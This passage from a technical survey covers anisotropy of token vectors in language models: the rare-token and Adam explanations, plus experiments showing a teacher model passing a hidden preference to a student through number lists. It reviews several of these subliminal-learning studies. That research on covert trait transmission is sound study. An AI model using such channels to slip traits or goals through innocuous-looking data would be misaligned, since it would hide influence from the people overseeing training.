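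These results fit the view that the bottleneck harms learning, but each has another possible explanation. Blocking the gradient also prevented the lower layers from developing hidden states suited to copying, which would weaken almost any new component. Using bytes removed both the loss of gradient and the limit on what the model could express. The copy head also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size from 8,000 to 512,000, while an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy at the largest. But copying from an earlier position doesn't require learning a separate output vector for each symbol, so the copy head avoids the shortage of examples as well as the bottleneck.

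## The view that token frequency and the optimizer crowd the token vectors

Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and the usual training algorithm takes larger steps for rare tokens than for common ones. Several researchers think these two facts cause the output vectors to crowd into a narrow cone. If they are right, a wide model can develop the same cone as a narrow one, so crowding need not mean that a model has run out of dimensions.

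### Why rare tokens drift together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named the phenomenon in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a standard English–German translation model with tied matrices and found a positive cosine similarity between almost every pair of token vectors. In contrast, the vectors from Word2Vec, an older method of learning word vectors, spread around the origin, as did the output rows of an image classifier.

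Their explanation starts from the gradient for a single output vector:

$$\nabla_{w_i} \mathcal{L} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

As before, $p_i - y_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to token $i$'s logit, negative for the correct token and positive for all others. A training step moves the correct token's vector towards the hidden state $h$ and every other vector away from it. Even a word as common as "is" makes up only about 1% of the text, so nearly every update to a token's vector is a push away from some hidden state. If the hidden states share a component, the pushes add up, and the vectors of rare tokens drift in roughly the same direction.

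To make this precise, Gao and colleagues considered a token that never occurs in the training data and held everything else fixed. Its output vector $w$ affects the loss only by taking probability from other tokens, so training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\left(e^{h_m \cdot w} + C_m\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of contexts and $C_m$ is the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens in context $m$. Suppose some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving $w$ along this *uniformly negative direction* lowers every term, however far $w$ has already gone, so the best $w$ is infinitely far away.

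A direction that lowers a token's logit in every context exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states. For the hidden states (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −0.5), moving the token vector in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the logit in all three contexts. For (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the origin lies inside the triangle they form, so any move that lowers the token's logit in the last two contexts raises it in the first.

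Hidden states that spread evenly around the origin would fail the condition once there were well over twice as many of them as coordinates. But Gao and colleagues show that models with layer normalization, a rescaling of the hidden state before the output layer, almost always meet it. Layer normalization gives the coordinates a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies coordinate $j$ by a learned number $g_j$ and adds a learned number $b_j$. The values $(h_j - b_j)/g_j$ therefore sum to zero, and every hidden state satisfies

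$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

The right side is the same in every context, so unless it is zero, either $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$ or its opposite is a uniformly negative direction at any width. The Llama and Qwen3 models use a simpler normalization that neither centres the coordinates nor adds $b_j$, so whether the condition holds for them depends on what their hidden states have in common.

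Real tokens do occur sometimes, and each occurrence pulls the vector back. Gao and colleagues split a rare token's loss into a part from sentences without the token and a part, with weight $\varepsilon$, from sentences that contain it. They assume that the first part curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction, and that the second stays within $\pm B$ and curves downwards by at most $\beta$. For small $\varepsilon$, the best vector for the whole loss, $w_\varepsilon^*$, is then close to the best vector for the first part alone, $w^*$:

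$$\lVert w^* - w_\varepsilon^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha + \beta)}$$

If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $B$ are all 1 and the token occurs in one sentence in 10,000, the two vectors are at most about 0.02 apart. Most sentences that lack one rare token also lack any other given rare token, so the vectors of two rare tokens should end up close together. The theorem assumes that all other parameters are fixed, and its assumption about upward curvature holds only if something, such as weight decay, stops the vectors from growing without limit.

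This drift can also be useful because it lets an output layer without a per-token bias encode that a token is rare. Moving a rare token's vector along the direction that layer normalization creates lowers the token's logit by the same amount in every context.

### The cosine penalty

Gao and colleagues tried to widen the cone by adding the average cosine similarity between token vectors to the loss:

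$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\gamma}{V^2} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \hat{w}_i \cdot \hat{w}_j, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty improved perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2.0 points. It also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by 1.08 points for English-to-German translation and 0.93 for German-to-English.

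These gains suggest that something about the vectors had held the models back, but not necessarily their crowding into few dimensions. The double sum equals $\lVert \sum_i \hat{w}_i \rVert^2 - V$, so the penalty only pushes the average of the unit vectors towards zero. If half the tokens pointed one way and half the opposite way, the penalty would be as low as possible, yet the matrix would have rank 1. In 2020, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty.

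### A shift of the whole vocabulary

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argue in *Too Much in Common* that the token vectors share a displacement from the origin rather than truly occupying a narrow cone. Subtracting their average leaves them pointing almost evenly in all directions. Like Gao and colleagues, they attribute the displacement to movements that accumulate over many training steps: at every step, all vectors except the correct token's move in the same direction.

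Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, noticed a gap in this explanation. The pushes away from $h$ are numerous, but each is proportional to the token's probability, and together they exactly balance the single push towards $h$:

$$\sum_i \nabla_{w_i} \mathcal{L} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - \sum_i y_i\Big) h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0$$

The softmax loss gradients for the output vectors sum to zero, and plain gradient descent scales them all equally, so its updates never move the average output vector, with or without momentum. The vectors of rare tokens can still drift away from those of common ones, but a shift of the whole vocabulary must have another cause.

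The two researchers found that cause in Adam, the optimizer behind most language models. Adam divides a running average of each gradient, $\hat{m}_i$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat{v}_i$:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \, \frac{\hat{m}_i}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. In their measurements, $\hat{v}_i$ was roughly proportional to the token's frequency. For the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times as large.

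In the toy model with hidden state (1, 2), suppose that "cat" comes next and is 100 times as common as each of the other tokens. Ignoring the running average of the gradient and the overall step size, the output vectors move by these multiples of $h$:

| Token | Plain gradient descent | Relative scale in Adam | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | −0.57 | 10 | −5.7 |
| seven | −0.21 | 10 | −2.1 |
| cat | +0.79 | 1 | +0.79 |
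| the | −0.01 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | | −7.1 |

When a rare token is the correct one, its enlarged step goes towards $h$, so a single step does not determine the long-run direction of its vector. But an untrained model gives each token a probability of about $1/V$, which is too high for most of the vocabulary, so early in training the vectors of these rarer tokens move away from the average hidden state on balance. Adam enlarges their steps more than those of the few common tokens moving towards it.

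### Removing the shift

To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each $\hat{v}_i$ with the average over the vocabulary, so that Adam scales the updates to all token vectors equally. They called this method *Coupled Adam* and used ordinary Adam for the rest of the model. Some of their results follow, with ordinary Adam first in each pair. The relative shift is the length of the average token vector divided by the average length of the token vectors.

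| Model size | Training tokens | Relative shift | Test loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5 billion | 0.67 → 0.01 | 3.14 → 3.12 | 34.0% → 33.9% |
| 125M | 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M | 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3B | 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 1.3B | 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
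| 2.6B | 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 2.6B | 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

If all token vectors had the same length, the average cosine similarity would be about the square of the relative shift. A shift of 0.82 would give an average cosine of about 0.67, and a shift of 0.03 would give about 0.001. One change to the optimizer removed most of the shift in every model, which is strong evidence that Adam's per-token scaling causes it. Some shift remained in the larger models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes this remainder, because their derivation covers only the gradients from the output side.

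The effect on performance is less consistent. After 20 billion tokens, the smaller models' loss improved by 0.03 to 0.06. The 1.3B and 2.6B models got worse when trained on a roughly compute-optimal amount of data. With four times as much data, their loss improved by 0.001 and 0.002, differences too small to interpret from one run each.

Coupled Adam changes more than the average vector, because it slows updates to the vectors of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, it moved the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector from −0.66 to +0.77. The improvement in loss may come from this change and not from removing the shift in the average vector.

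### What a common shift costs

As the toy model showed, adding the same vector $c$ to every output vector changes no probability, because each logit gains the same term, $c \cdot h$, and softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c \cdot h}} = \frac{e^{c \cdot h}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{c \cdot h} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The gradient that reaches the layers below does not change either, because the common shift $c$ adds only $c \sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$ to it. A cone that comes from a common shift therefore does not reduce a model's expressive power. The rank limit is separate from this shift. Subtracting the average output vector changes the rank of $W$ by at most one, so it cannot remove the limit, and widening the model does not prevent the shift.

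A shift shared by all token vectors can still make an output layer look degenerate. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the mean of the token vectors has length 2.14, while the individual vectors have an average length of about 2.6. If the vectors were otherwise evenly spread, the largest singular value would be about 40 times as large as each of the others, but the effective rank would fall only from 768 to about 670. A sudden rise in the largest singular value, such as the one in small Pythia models, could therefore partly reflect a harmless shift.

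Cosine similarities are even more sensitive, and in the toy model their average jumped from −0.05 to 0.96. Researchers who use raw cosines to look for coupled tokens could mistake the common shift for a relationship between particular tokens. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the mean vector before computing cosines, following a 2018 method by Mu and Viswanath.

However, the shift can be harmful. In a tied model, it changes the vectors that enter the first layer. It can also make logits so large that rounding errors matter. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding 128.5 down to 128 lowers it to 9.1%.

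They trained models of 16M to 221M parameters at seven learning rates, and the unmodified models often failed at the highest rates. They measured this by the average gap between the final loss at each learning rate and the loss at the best one. For the unmodified, untied 221M model, the gap was 0.41. Subtracting the average output vector after every step reduced it to 0.06. Capping the size of the logits, which does not spread out the vectors, reduced it to 0.07. The instability therefore seems to come from large logits, and the shared direction matters mainly because it makes them large.

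### Hidden states and self-attention

The accounts of rare tokens and Adam concern the token matrices, but the hidden states inside a model are often crowded too. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) proposed that this crowding comes from self-attention, the step in which each position in a text collects information from other positions.

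Rare tokens do not seem to be the only cause of crowding, because it also occurs in models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, which should mostly avoid the rare-token problem. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity of hidden states in five such models, and each had at least one clearly crowded layer. The models that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to be more crowded than the others. Godey and colleagues also found crowding in speech and vision models, where rare words cannot be the cause. Speech transformers had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Of the four vision transformers, BEiT and DEiT had crowded layers, but ViT and MiT did not. Most of the convolutional vision networks were not crowded.

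Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours concentrated attention, which in turn distorts the hidden states. Self-attention computes two vectors for each position, a *query* $q_i$ and a *key* $k_j$. Position $i$ weights position $j$ in proportion to $e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Adding the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer layer made attention concentrate on fewer positions, and the layer's outputs were slightly more crowded than its inputs. In MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints, the average query and the average key drifted in the same or opposite directions during training while attention grew more concentrated.

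The alignment of the two averages cannot concentrate attention by itself. Write $q_i = \bar{q} + \delta_i$ and $k_j = \bar{k} + \kappa_j$, where $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{k}$ are the averages. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \kappa_j + \delta_i \cdot \kappa_j$$

The first term is the same for every position $j$, so softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a common shift of the output vectors. A large average query can still concentrate attention through the second term, which favours the same positions for every query. This would also explain the result for the untrained layer. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show only a correlation and that attention might concentrate without crowding.

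Crowding also occurs without self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 among the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information through a text by another mechanism. These states are a different kind of vector from a transformer's hidden states, so their cosines are not directly comparable.

In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer reached the opposite conclusion to Godey and colleagues. They examined token matrices and final-layer hidden states, and found that the vectors are more evenly spread in large Pythia models than in similar models from other families. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute this to the absence of weight tying.

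The papers' measurements contradict each other less than their titles do. Godey and colleagues examined every layer and found that most transformers have some crowded layers. Their separate study of small models found the same in Pythia, but the last layer of the larger Pythia models was not crowded, in line with Machina and Mercer. Crowding is common inside transformers but need not reach the output layer. Untied matrices are not enough to prevent it there, since the smallest Pythia models are untied and have a crowded last layer. Crowded output vectors also do not imply crowded hidden states. In 108 small models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that final hidden states had low cosine similarity even when the output vectors were closely aligned.

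A shared component has a different effect in final hidden states than in output vectors. Adding $c$ to every final hidden state adds $w_i \cdot c$ to the logit of token $i$, which acts as a fixed bias for that token and can make common tokens more likely in every context. A high average cosine between hidden states may therefore mean that the model stores token frequencies in the shared component, not that it represents different contexts too similarly. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates with very large values, which they call "rogue dimensions", can also dominate the average.

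### Whether removing anisotropy improves models

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes degenerate text to anisotropic token representations. It reports large improvements from combining a training method that spreads these representations out with a new way of choosing tokens, so the results do not isolate the effect of the spreading.

Other results are less favourable. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ding and colleagues in which making models more isotropic often brought no statistically significant gain, and two later studies in which anisotropy did not harm the clustering of texts. Their own models include several counterexamples. Models whose learning rate ended at 10% of its peak had output layers with a higher effective rank, but a worse loss, than models whose learning rate fell to 1% or less. After further training on Python code, the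 models with the most collapsed output layers tended to do best on text like their original training data, but the models that did best on the Python code usually had a high effective rank.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained the token vectors of the 125M model with plain gradient descent plus momentum. As expected from their derivation, the average vector stayed close to zero, and the vectors were more evenly spread than with either version of Adam. After 5 billion tokens, this model's loss was 3.17, higher than ordinary Adam's 3.14 and Coupled Adam's 3.12. After 20 billion tokens, its loss was 3.00, lower than ordinary Adam's 3.03 but still higher than Coupled Adam's 2.97. The optimizer evidently affects learning in ways other than by changing how evenly the vectors are spread.

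Another experiment varied the step size for the token vectors under Coupled Adam. A common isotropy score, which is 1 for evenly spread vectors, ranged from 0.97 down to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The score fell mainly because the vectors grew longer. The relative shift never exceeded 0.06, so the vectors did not form a narrow cone. A very low isotropy score can therefore occur without a narrow cone or a noticeably higher loss, but the experiment does not show whether a narrow cone is harmless.

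The benefits of Coupled Adam are clearer when people use the token vectors directly. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and reference ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 with ordinary Adam to 0.57 with Coupled Adam. In the 2.6B model trained on 210 billion tokens, it rose from 0.54 to 0.67. A large component common to all the vectors hides differences between words, so removing it makes cosine similarity more informative even when next-token predictions barely improve.

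The similarity that remains between token vectors after subtracting their average affects a model's preferences among tokens more than the shift common to all the vectors does. Rare tokens that received nearly the same updates can stay similar even after this subtraction, in a model of any width.

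## The view that token preferences leak through overlapping output vectors

If two tokens have similar output vectors, a change that favours one should also favour the other. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that subliminal learning works this way and that the softmax bottleneck forces the vectors to overlap. They did not measure the vectors. Later measurements showed that overlap can carry a preference from one token to another, but mostly between tokens with related meanings. They gave little evidence that a shortage of coordinates causes the overlap.

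### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the phenomenon in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were purely lists of numbers and trained a second copy of the same model, the *student*, on 10,000 of them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than it had before the training.

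The same happened with other animals and with trees. The transfer failed when the two models had different base models, such as a Qwen2.5 student and a GPT-4.1 nano teacher. The lists therefore seem to carry a signal specific to one model, rather than a link between numbers and owls that any model could pick up.

### The entanglement hypothesis

Zur and colleagues call two tokens *entangled* if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. They explain the owl experiment in three steps:

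1. A teacher that loves owls gives "owl" a higher probability, even while it is writing numbers.
2. This also raises the probability of numbers entangled with "owl", such as "087", so they appear more often in the lists.
3. Training on the lists makes "087" more likely in the student, which makes "owl" more likely too.

An entangled number may still be improbable at any one point in a list. Zur and colleagues suppose that a slight increase in its probability adds up over tens of thousands of sampled numbers.

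They trace entanglement to the softmax bottleneck. The model has far more tokens than coordinates, so it cannot give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. They argue that tokens sharing directions become entangled.

### How overlap couples two tokens

Suppose the hidden state $h$ moves a small distance along the output vector of token $a$, to $h + \varepsilon w_a$. The logit of any other token $b$ then changes by

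$$\Delta z_b = w_b \cdot (h + \varepsilon w_a) - w_b \cdot h = \varepsilon \, w_a \cdot w_b$$

The logit of $a$ itself changes by $\varepsilon \lVert w_a \rVert^2$. For every point that $a$ gains, $b$ therefore gains

$$\frac{\Delta z_b}{\Delta z_a} = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\lVert w_a \rVert^2} = \cos(w_a, w_b)\,\frac{\lVert w_b \rVert}{\lVert w_a \rVert}$$

Two tokens are not coupled if their output vectors are perpendicular. The dot product is symmetric, so under the hypothesis a preference for "owl" can make "087" more likely in the teacher, and training on "087" can make "owl" more likely in the student.

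As the toy model showed, a higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability. For a small step, the change in log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_b \approx \varepsilon \, w_a \cdot (w_b - \bar{w}), \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

So $b$ becomes more likely only if it overlaps with $a$ more than the average token does, weighting each token by its current probability.

A training step towards $a$ moves the hidden state along $w_a - \bar{w}$, a slightly different direction from $w_a$. The coupling then becomes $(w_a - \bar{w}) \cdot (w_b - \bar{w})$. This is still symmetric, and adding the same vector to every output vector does not change it. But it can have the opposite sign from the effect of moving along $w_a$ itself. In the toy model with hidden state (1, 2), moving along the vector for "owl" raised the probability of "seven" and lowered that of "cat". A training step towards "owl"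 does the reverse, with a coupling of −0.15 for "seven" and +0.03 for "cat". The similarity of two output vectors is therefore only a rough guide to how raising one token's probability affects the other's in a given context.

A shortage of coordinates would by itself produce much too little coupling to explain what Zur and colleagues found when they put numbers in prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and Velmurugan counts 1,110 tokens in its vocabulary that are numbers of up to three digits. If all output vectors had the same length and pointed in random directions, the cosine between "owl" and a number would typically be about 0.016, and the largest would be about 0.05. Raising the logit of "owl" by 5 would then raise the logit of the number with the largest cosine by about 0.25, making that number nearly 30% more likely relative to one with no overlap. An excess of that size could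 leave a statistical trace in a large set of lists.

### Prompting with a number

Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and picked out the number with the highest probability among the possible answers. Then they told the model that it loved that number and asked the same question. When the number was "087", "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being among the five most likely answers. Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

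By Zur and colleagues' count, prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on number lists had worked for 7 of 18 in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. Zur and colleagues infer that entanglement drives both effects, but these six animals are weak evidence for that. If the two sets of results were unrelated, one would still expect both methods to work for four or five animals and neither to work for three or four.

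They also examined the number lists that Qwen2.5-7B wrote as a teacher. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists, often enough to identify the animal from the numbers alone. This supports the second step of the hypothesis, since a love of owls makes some of the same numbers more likely in both settings. It doesn't show whether overlapping output vectors are the reason.

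In a further experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher wrote its lists without any token whose probability was below 5%, and the rate at which the love of owls transferred fell from 60% to about 28%. Zur and colleagues conclude that low-probability tokens contribute to subliminal learning but do not fully explain it. However, the filter also makes the lists less varied, since at most 20 tokens can each have a probability of 5% or more, and this reduced variety alone might weaken the transfer.

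The jump in the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90% is hard to attribute to the output layer. It multiplies the odds by about 900, so the logit of "cat" has to rise by about 6.8 relative to its competitors. If this came only from the hidden state moving along a number's output vector, and that vector had the same length as the one for "cat" and a cosine of 0.3 with it, the number's own logit would rise by about 23. The model would then probably have answered with the number instead of an animal. The effect more likely comes from the layers below, which process the number as part of the input and need not involve its output vector.

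Another problem is that Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so "23" and "087" have no output vectors of their own. A coupling could still occur through the digits' vectors, but the digits 2 and 3 appear in many other numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B is also not a very small model. Its hidden states have several thousand coordinates, which by the earlier estimate is more than enough to set the probabilities of the likely animals independently.

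### The same overlap with and without the effect

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, repeated the prompting test on Llama-3.2-1B with 56 animals. For each animal, they took the number that most raised the animal's probability compared with an empty prompt. The probability rose for 52 animals, and more than tenfold for 35 of them.

Ratios like these can exaggerate the effect for rare answers, since an animal whose probability goes from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as a tenfold rise. When Chauhan and Shah used the difference between probabilities instead, they counted a rise for 41 animals. The exact number is uncertain because the two counts differ, though they should agree, since a ratio above 1 always means a positive difference.

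Their comparison of two versions of the model is more informative. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. In a sample of 20 animals, the effect appeared for 18 in the instruct version and one in the base version. Yet the two versions have almost the same output matrix, with a correlation of 0.979 between their entries.

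Overlap between output vectors is therefore not enough to produce the effect. This fits the formula for the coupling, in which overlap passes on a change in the hidden state but does not cause that change. A base model may not treat "you love 23" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah describe the overlap as necessary but not sufficient, but they never altered the output vectors, so their comparison cannot show that it is necessary. They propose repeating the test with a neutral sentence such as "the number is 23" to check whether the instruct version responds to the mention of love or to any instruction. The comparison with an empty prompt is similarly ambiguous, because telling a model that it loves something might make some animals more likely whatever the number.

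### Measuring the output vectors

Velmurugan made the measurement missing from Zur and colleagues' work, using Llama-3.1-8B, which represents each number of up to three digits as a single token. For each of 18 animals, he correlated the cosine between the output vectors of the animal and a number with the animal's probability after a prompt about loving that number, across the 1,110 numbers. The average correlation was 0.188, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

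When Velmurugan replaced an animal's output vector with those of the other 17 animals, the average correlation was 0.155 lower. So some of the effect follows the overlap between the specific pair of tokens, but most of the variation between numbers has another source.

The hypothesis also predicts that the effect is symmetric, so numbers that become more likely when the model favors owls should also make owls more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between the effects in the two directions was only 0.109. Velmurugan scored all the digits of each three-digit number in order in two small Qwen3 models and found correlations of −0.050 and −0.048, which show no sign of symmetry.

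Two results suggest that output vectors may matter more when a student learns from a teacher's data than they do in prompting. Velmurugan found a correlation of 0.56 between his output-vector measure and published results on how well a preference for each of 16 animals transferred through training, but this fell short of his threshold after he corrected for testing several measures. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) examined preferences for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions. The geometry of entangled tokens in Qwen2.5-7B predicted which letters transferred most strongly. Both findings are correlations, and neither study removed the overlap to see whether the transfer stopped.

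### Removing the overlap

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, did remove it. His main experiments used Pythia-410M, whose input and output matrices are untied, so a researcher can change a token's output vector without changing its input vector. The teacher strongly favoured one token, such as "seven" or "owl". The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but the training loss left out the favoured token, so nothing directly rewarded the student for predicting it.

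The student picked up the preference anyway, which Madl calls *leakage*. On neutral prompts, the student's probability for the favoured token rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

The formula for the coupling suggests how the preference leaks. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives higher probabilities to tokens with similar output vectors, such as "eight", "nine" and "six". To match these probabilities, the student shifts its hidden states by a vector $\delta$ that points towards those tokens' output vectors. The logit of "seven" then rises by $w_{\text{seven}} \cdot \delta$, even though the loss excluded "seven". In line with this, a single shift $\delta$ accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much the logits of different tokens rose. Leakage was just as strong when Madl froze the output layer and trained only the layers below, so it does not require the output vectors to change.

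To test whether the overlap was responsible, Madl edited the student's output vector for the favoured token, $w_\tau$. He subtracted the part that lies in the space spanned by its nearest neighbours' output vectors:

$$w_\tau' = w_\tau - P w_\tau$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto that space. The new vector is perpendicular to all those neighbours, so moving a hidden state towards them no longer raises the favoured token's logit. Leakage fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change, and a student trained directly on the favoured token still learned to give it a probability of 0.93. Subtracting the part of $w_\tau$ that lies in a random space with the same number of dimensions had no effect on leakage. The result held for five differently trained teachers and for eight favoured tokens, and leakage fell gradually as more of the overlap was removed. Madl reports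 the same pattern in a much larger Pythia model.

The edit also shortens the vector, which complicates the interpretation. In the toy model, removing the overlap between "owl" (1, 1) and "seven" (2, 0) leaves (0, 1) for "owl", and its logit at the hidden state (1, 2) falls from 3 to 2. A token may rank lower simply because its vector is shorter. The random edit only partly controls for this, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the loss of length. For example, a random edit that removes 40 of 1,024 dimensions would remove only about 4% of the vector's squared length. Removing the overlap with close neighbours probably removes much more.

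Madl acknowledges that the edit shortens the vector, and two other tests avoid the problem. In one, the training loss left out the neighbours as well as the favoured token:

| Neighbours left out of the loss | Leakage |
|---|---|
| none | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Leaving out equally many random tokens of similar frequency kept leakage at 0.49, though this comparison was run only once. In the other test, Madl kept a trained student fixed and scored the favoured token with a series of substitute output vectors. Vectors that did not overlap with the neighbours produced no leakage. Across 27 substitutes, the logit tended to rise more when the overlap was greater (rank correlation 0.73). Together with the edit, these tests are strong evidence that overlap carries the preference in this setting.

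However, this setting differs slightly from the one Zur and colleagues wanted to explain. For "seven", the tokens that rose most were other number words. For "owl", they were differently capitalized forms of the same word and related words such as "eagle". Madl also reports leakage for some tokens whose meaning can't be inferred from their neighbours, but he did not test whether the output vectors for an animal and an arbitrary number overlap enough for a preference to leak from one to the other.

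### A weaker effect in number lists

Madl also tried a version closer to the owl experiment. The teacher preferred a particular digit, and the student trained on the teacher's number lists, again with the preferred digit left out of the loss. On neutral prompts, the student's probability for that digit averaged 0.017 over six digits, compared with 0.00015 before training. Removing the overlap reduced the probability to zero, but the random edit did not.

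This is about 110 times the starting probability, but far below the 0.5 that Madl found with random text. Part of the difference comes from the data, because the number lists raised the preferred digit's probability to only 0.07–0.23 even when that digit stayed in the loss. Madl calls overlap a "non-dominant" way for preferences to pass through number lists.

The test's setup also suits the overlap explanation better than the owl experiment's does. Of the 40 tokens with output vectors closest to the preferred digit's, 36 were numbers, so the lists contained mostly its neighbours. In the owl experiment, the preference would have to pass through numbers whose output vectors have no obvious reason to resemble that of "owl".

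In a variant of this experiment, the student saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position. Leakage was again 0.017 on number lists and fell only from 0.55 to 0.51 on random text. Overlap can therefore transmit a preference without the low-probability tokens that Zur and colleagues emphasized.

### The same neighbours in separately trained models

If output vectors overlapped only because a model had run out of directions, the set of overlapping tokens would be largely arbitrary and would probably differ in a second model. Madl compared Pythia-410M with a sibling model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same text. For each token, he listed the 40 nearest neighbours in each model and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct tokens on the two lists. The average was 0.66, or about 32 shared neighbours out of 40. For random tokens it was 0.00.

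His paper describes the sibling model in one place as having a new random seed and in another as having the same one. If both models started from the same random weights, some of their agreement could come from those weights. A comparison with RedPajama-3B removes this doubt, because other developers trained that model and it shares only its tokenizer with Pythia. In that comparison, the overlap averaged 0.68 across twelve tokens.

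This agreement suggests that the overlap is learned. Training text uses "seven" and "eight" in similar ways, so each model learns similar output vectors for them. Madl attributes the overlap to the bottleneck, arguing that a low-rank output layer forces tokens to share directions. But the rank limit does not explain why tokens have the same neighbours in two models, and nothing in these results suggests that a wider output layer would make the vectors for "seven" and "eight" less similar. Neighbours shared by both Pythia models had cosines about 0.1 higher than those found in only one, so any arbitrary overlap caused by having too few coordinates is more likely to be among the weaker neighbours.

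Learned structure of this kind fits poorly with the owl experiment. In Madl's tests, a preference for a token passed from a Pythia teacher to the separately trained sibling at full strength, and also to RedPajama-3B, as one would expect if tokens have similar neighbours in all three models. Cloud and colleagues, however, found that a preference for owls did not pass between different base models. If an overlap between "owl" and "087" carries that preference, other models must not share the overlap. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning does not need global token entanglement.

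## The view that token preferences travel by other routes

Most later studies of subliminal learning attribute it to the order of the numbers, the layers below the output layer, or the way researchers fine-tune the student, rather than to overlapping output vectors. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what a student learns from training, so it is much less useful for explaining why telling a model with fixed weights to love a number changes its favourite animal.

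### The order of the numbers

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in the teacher's answers, they destroyed the signal that students learn from.

Shuffling the lists does not change how often each number occurs. If a higher frequency of "087" transmitted a love of owls, as Zur and colleagues proposed, a student trained on shuffled lists should still learn to write "087" more often and come to favour owls.

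The gradient formula makes the point more precise. Averaged over all positions in the lists, training pushes the final hidden state in the direction

$$W^\top(\bar{y} - \bar{p})$$

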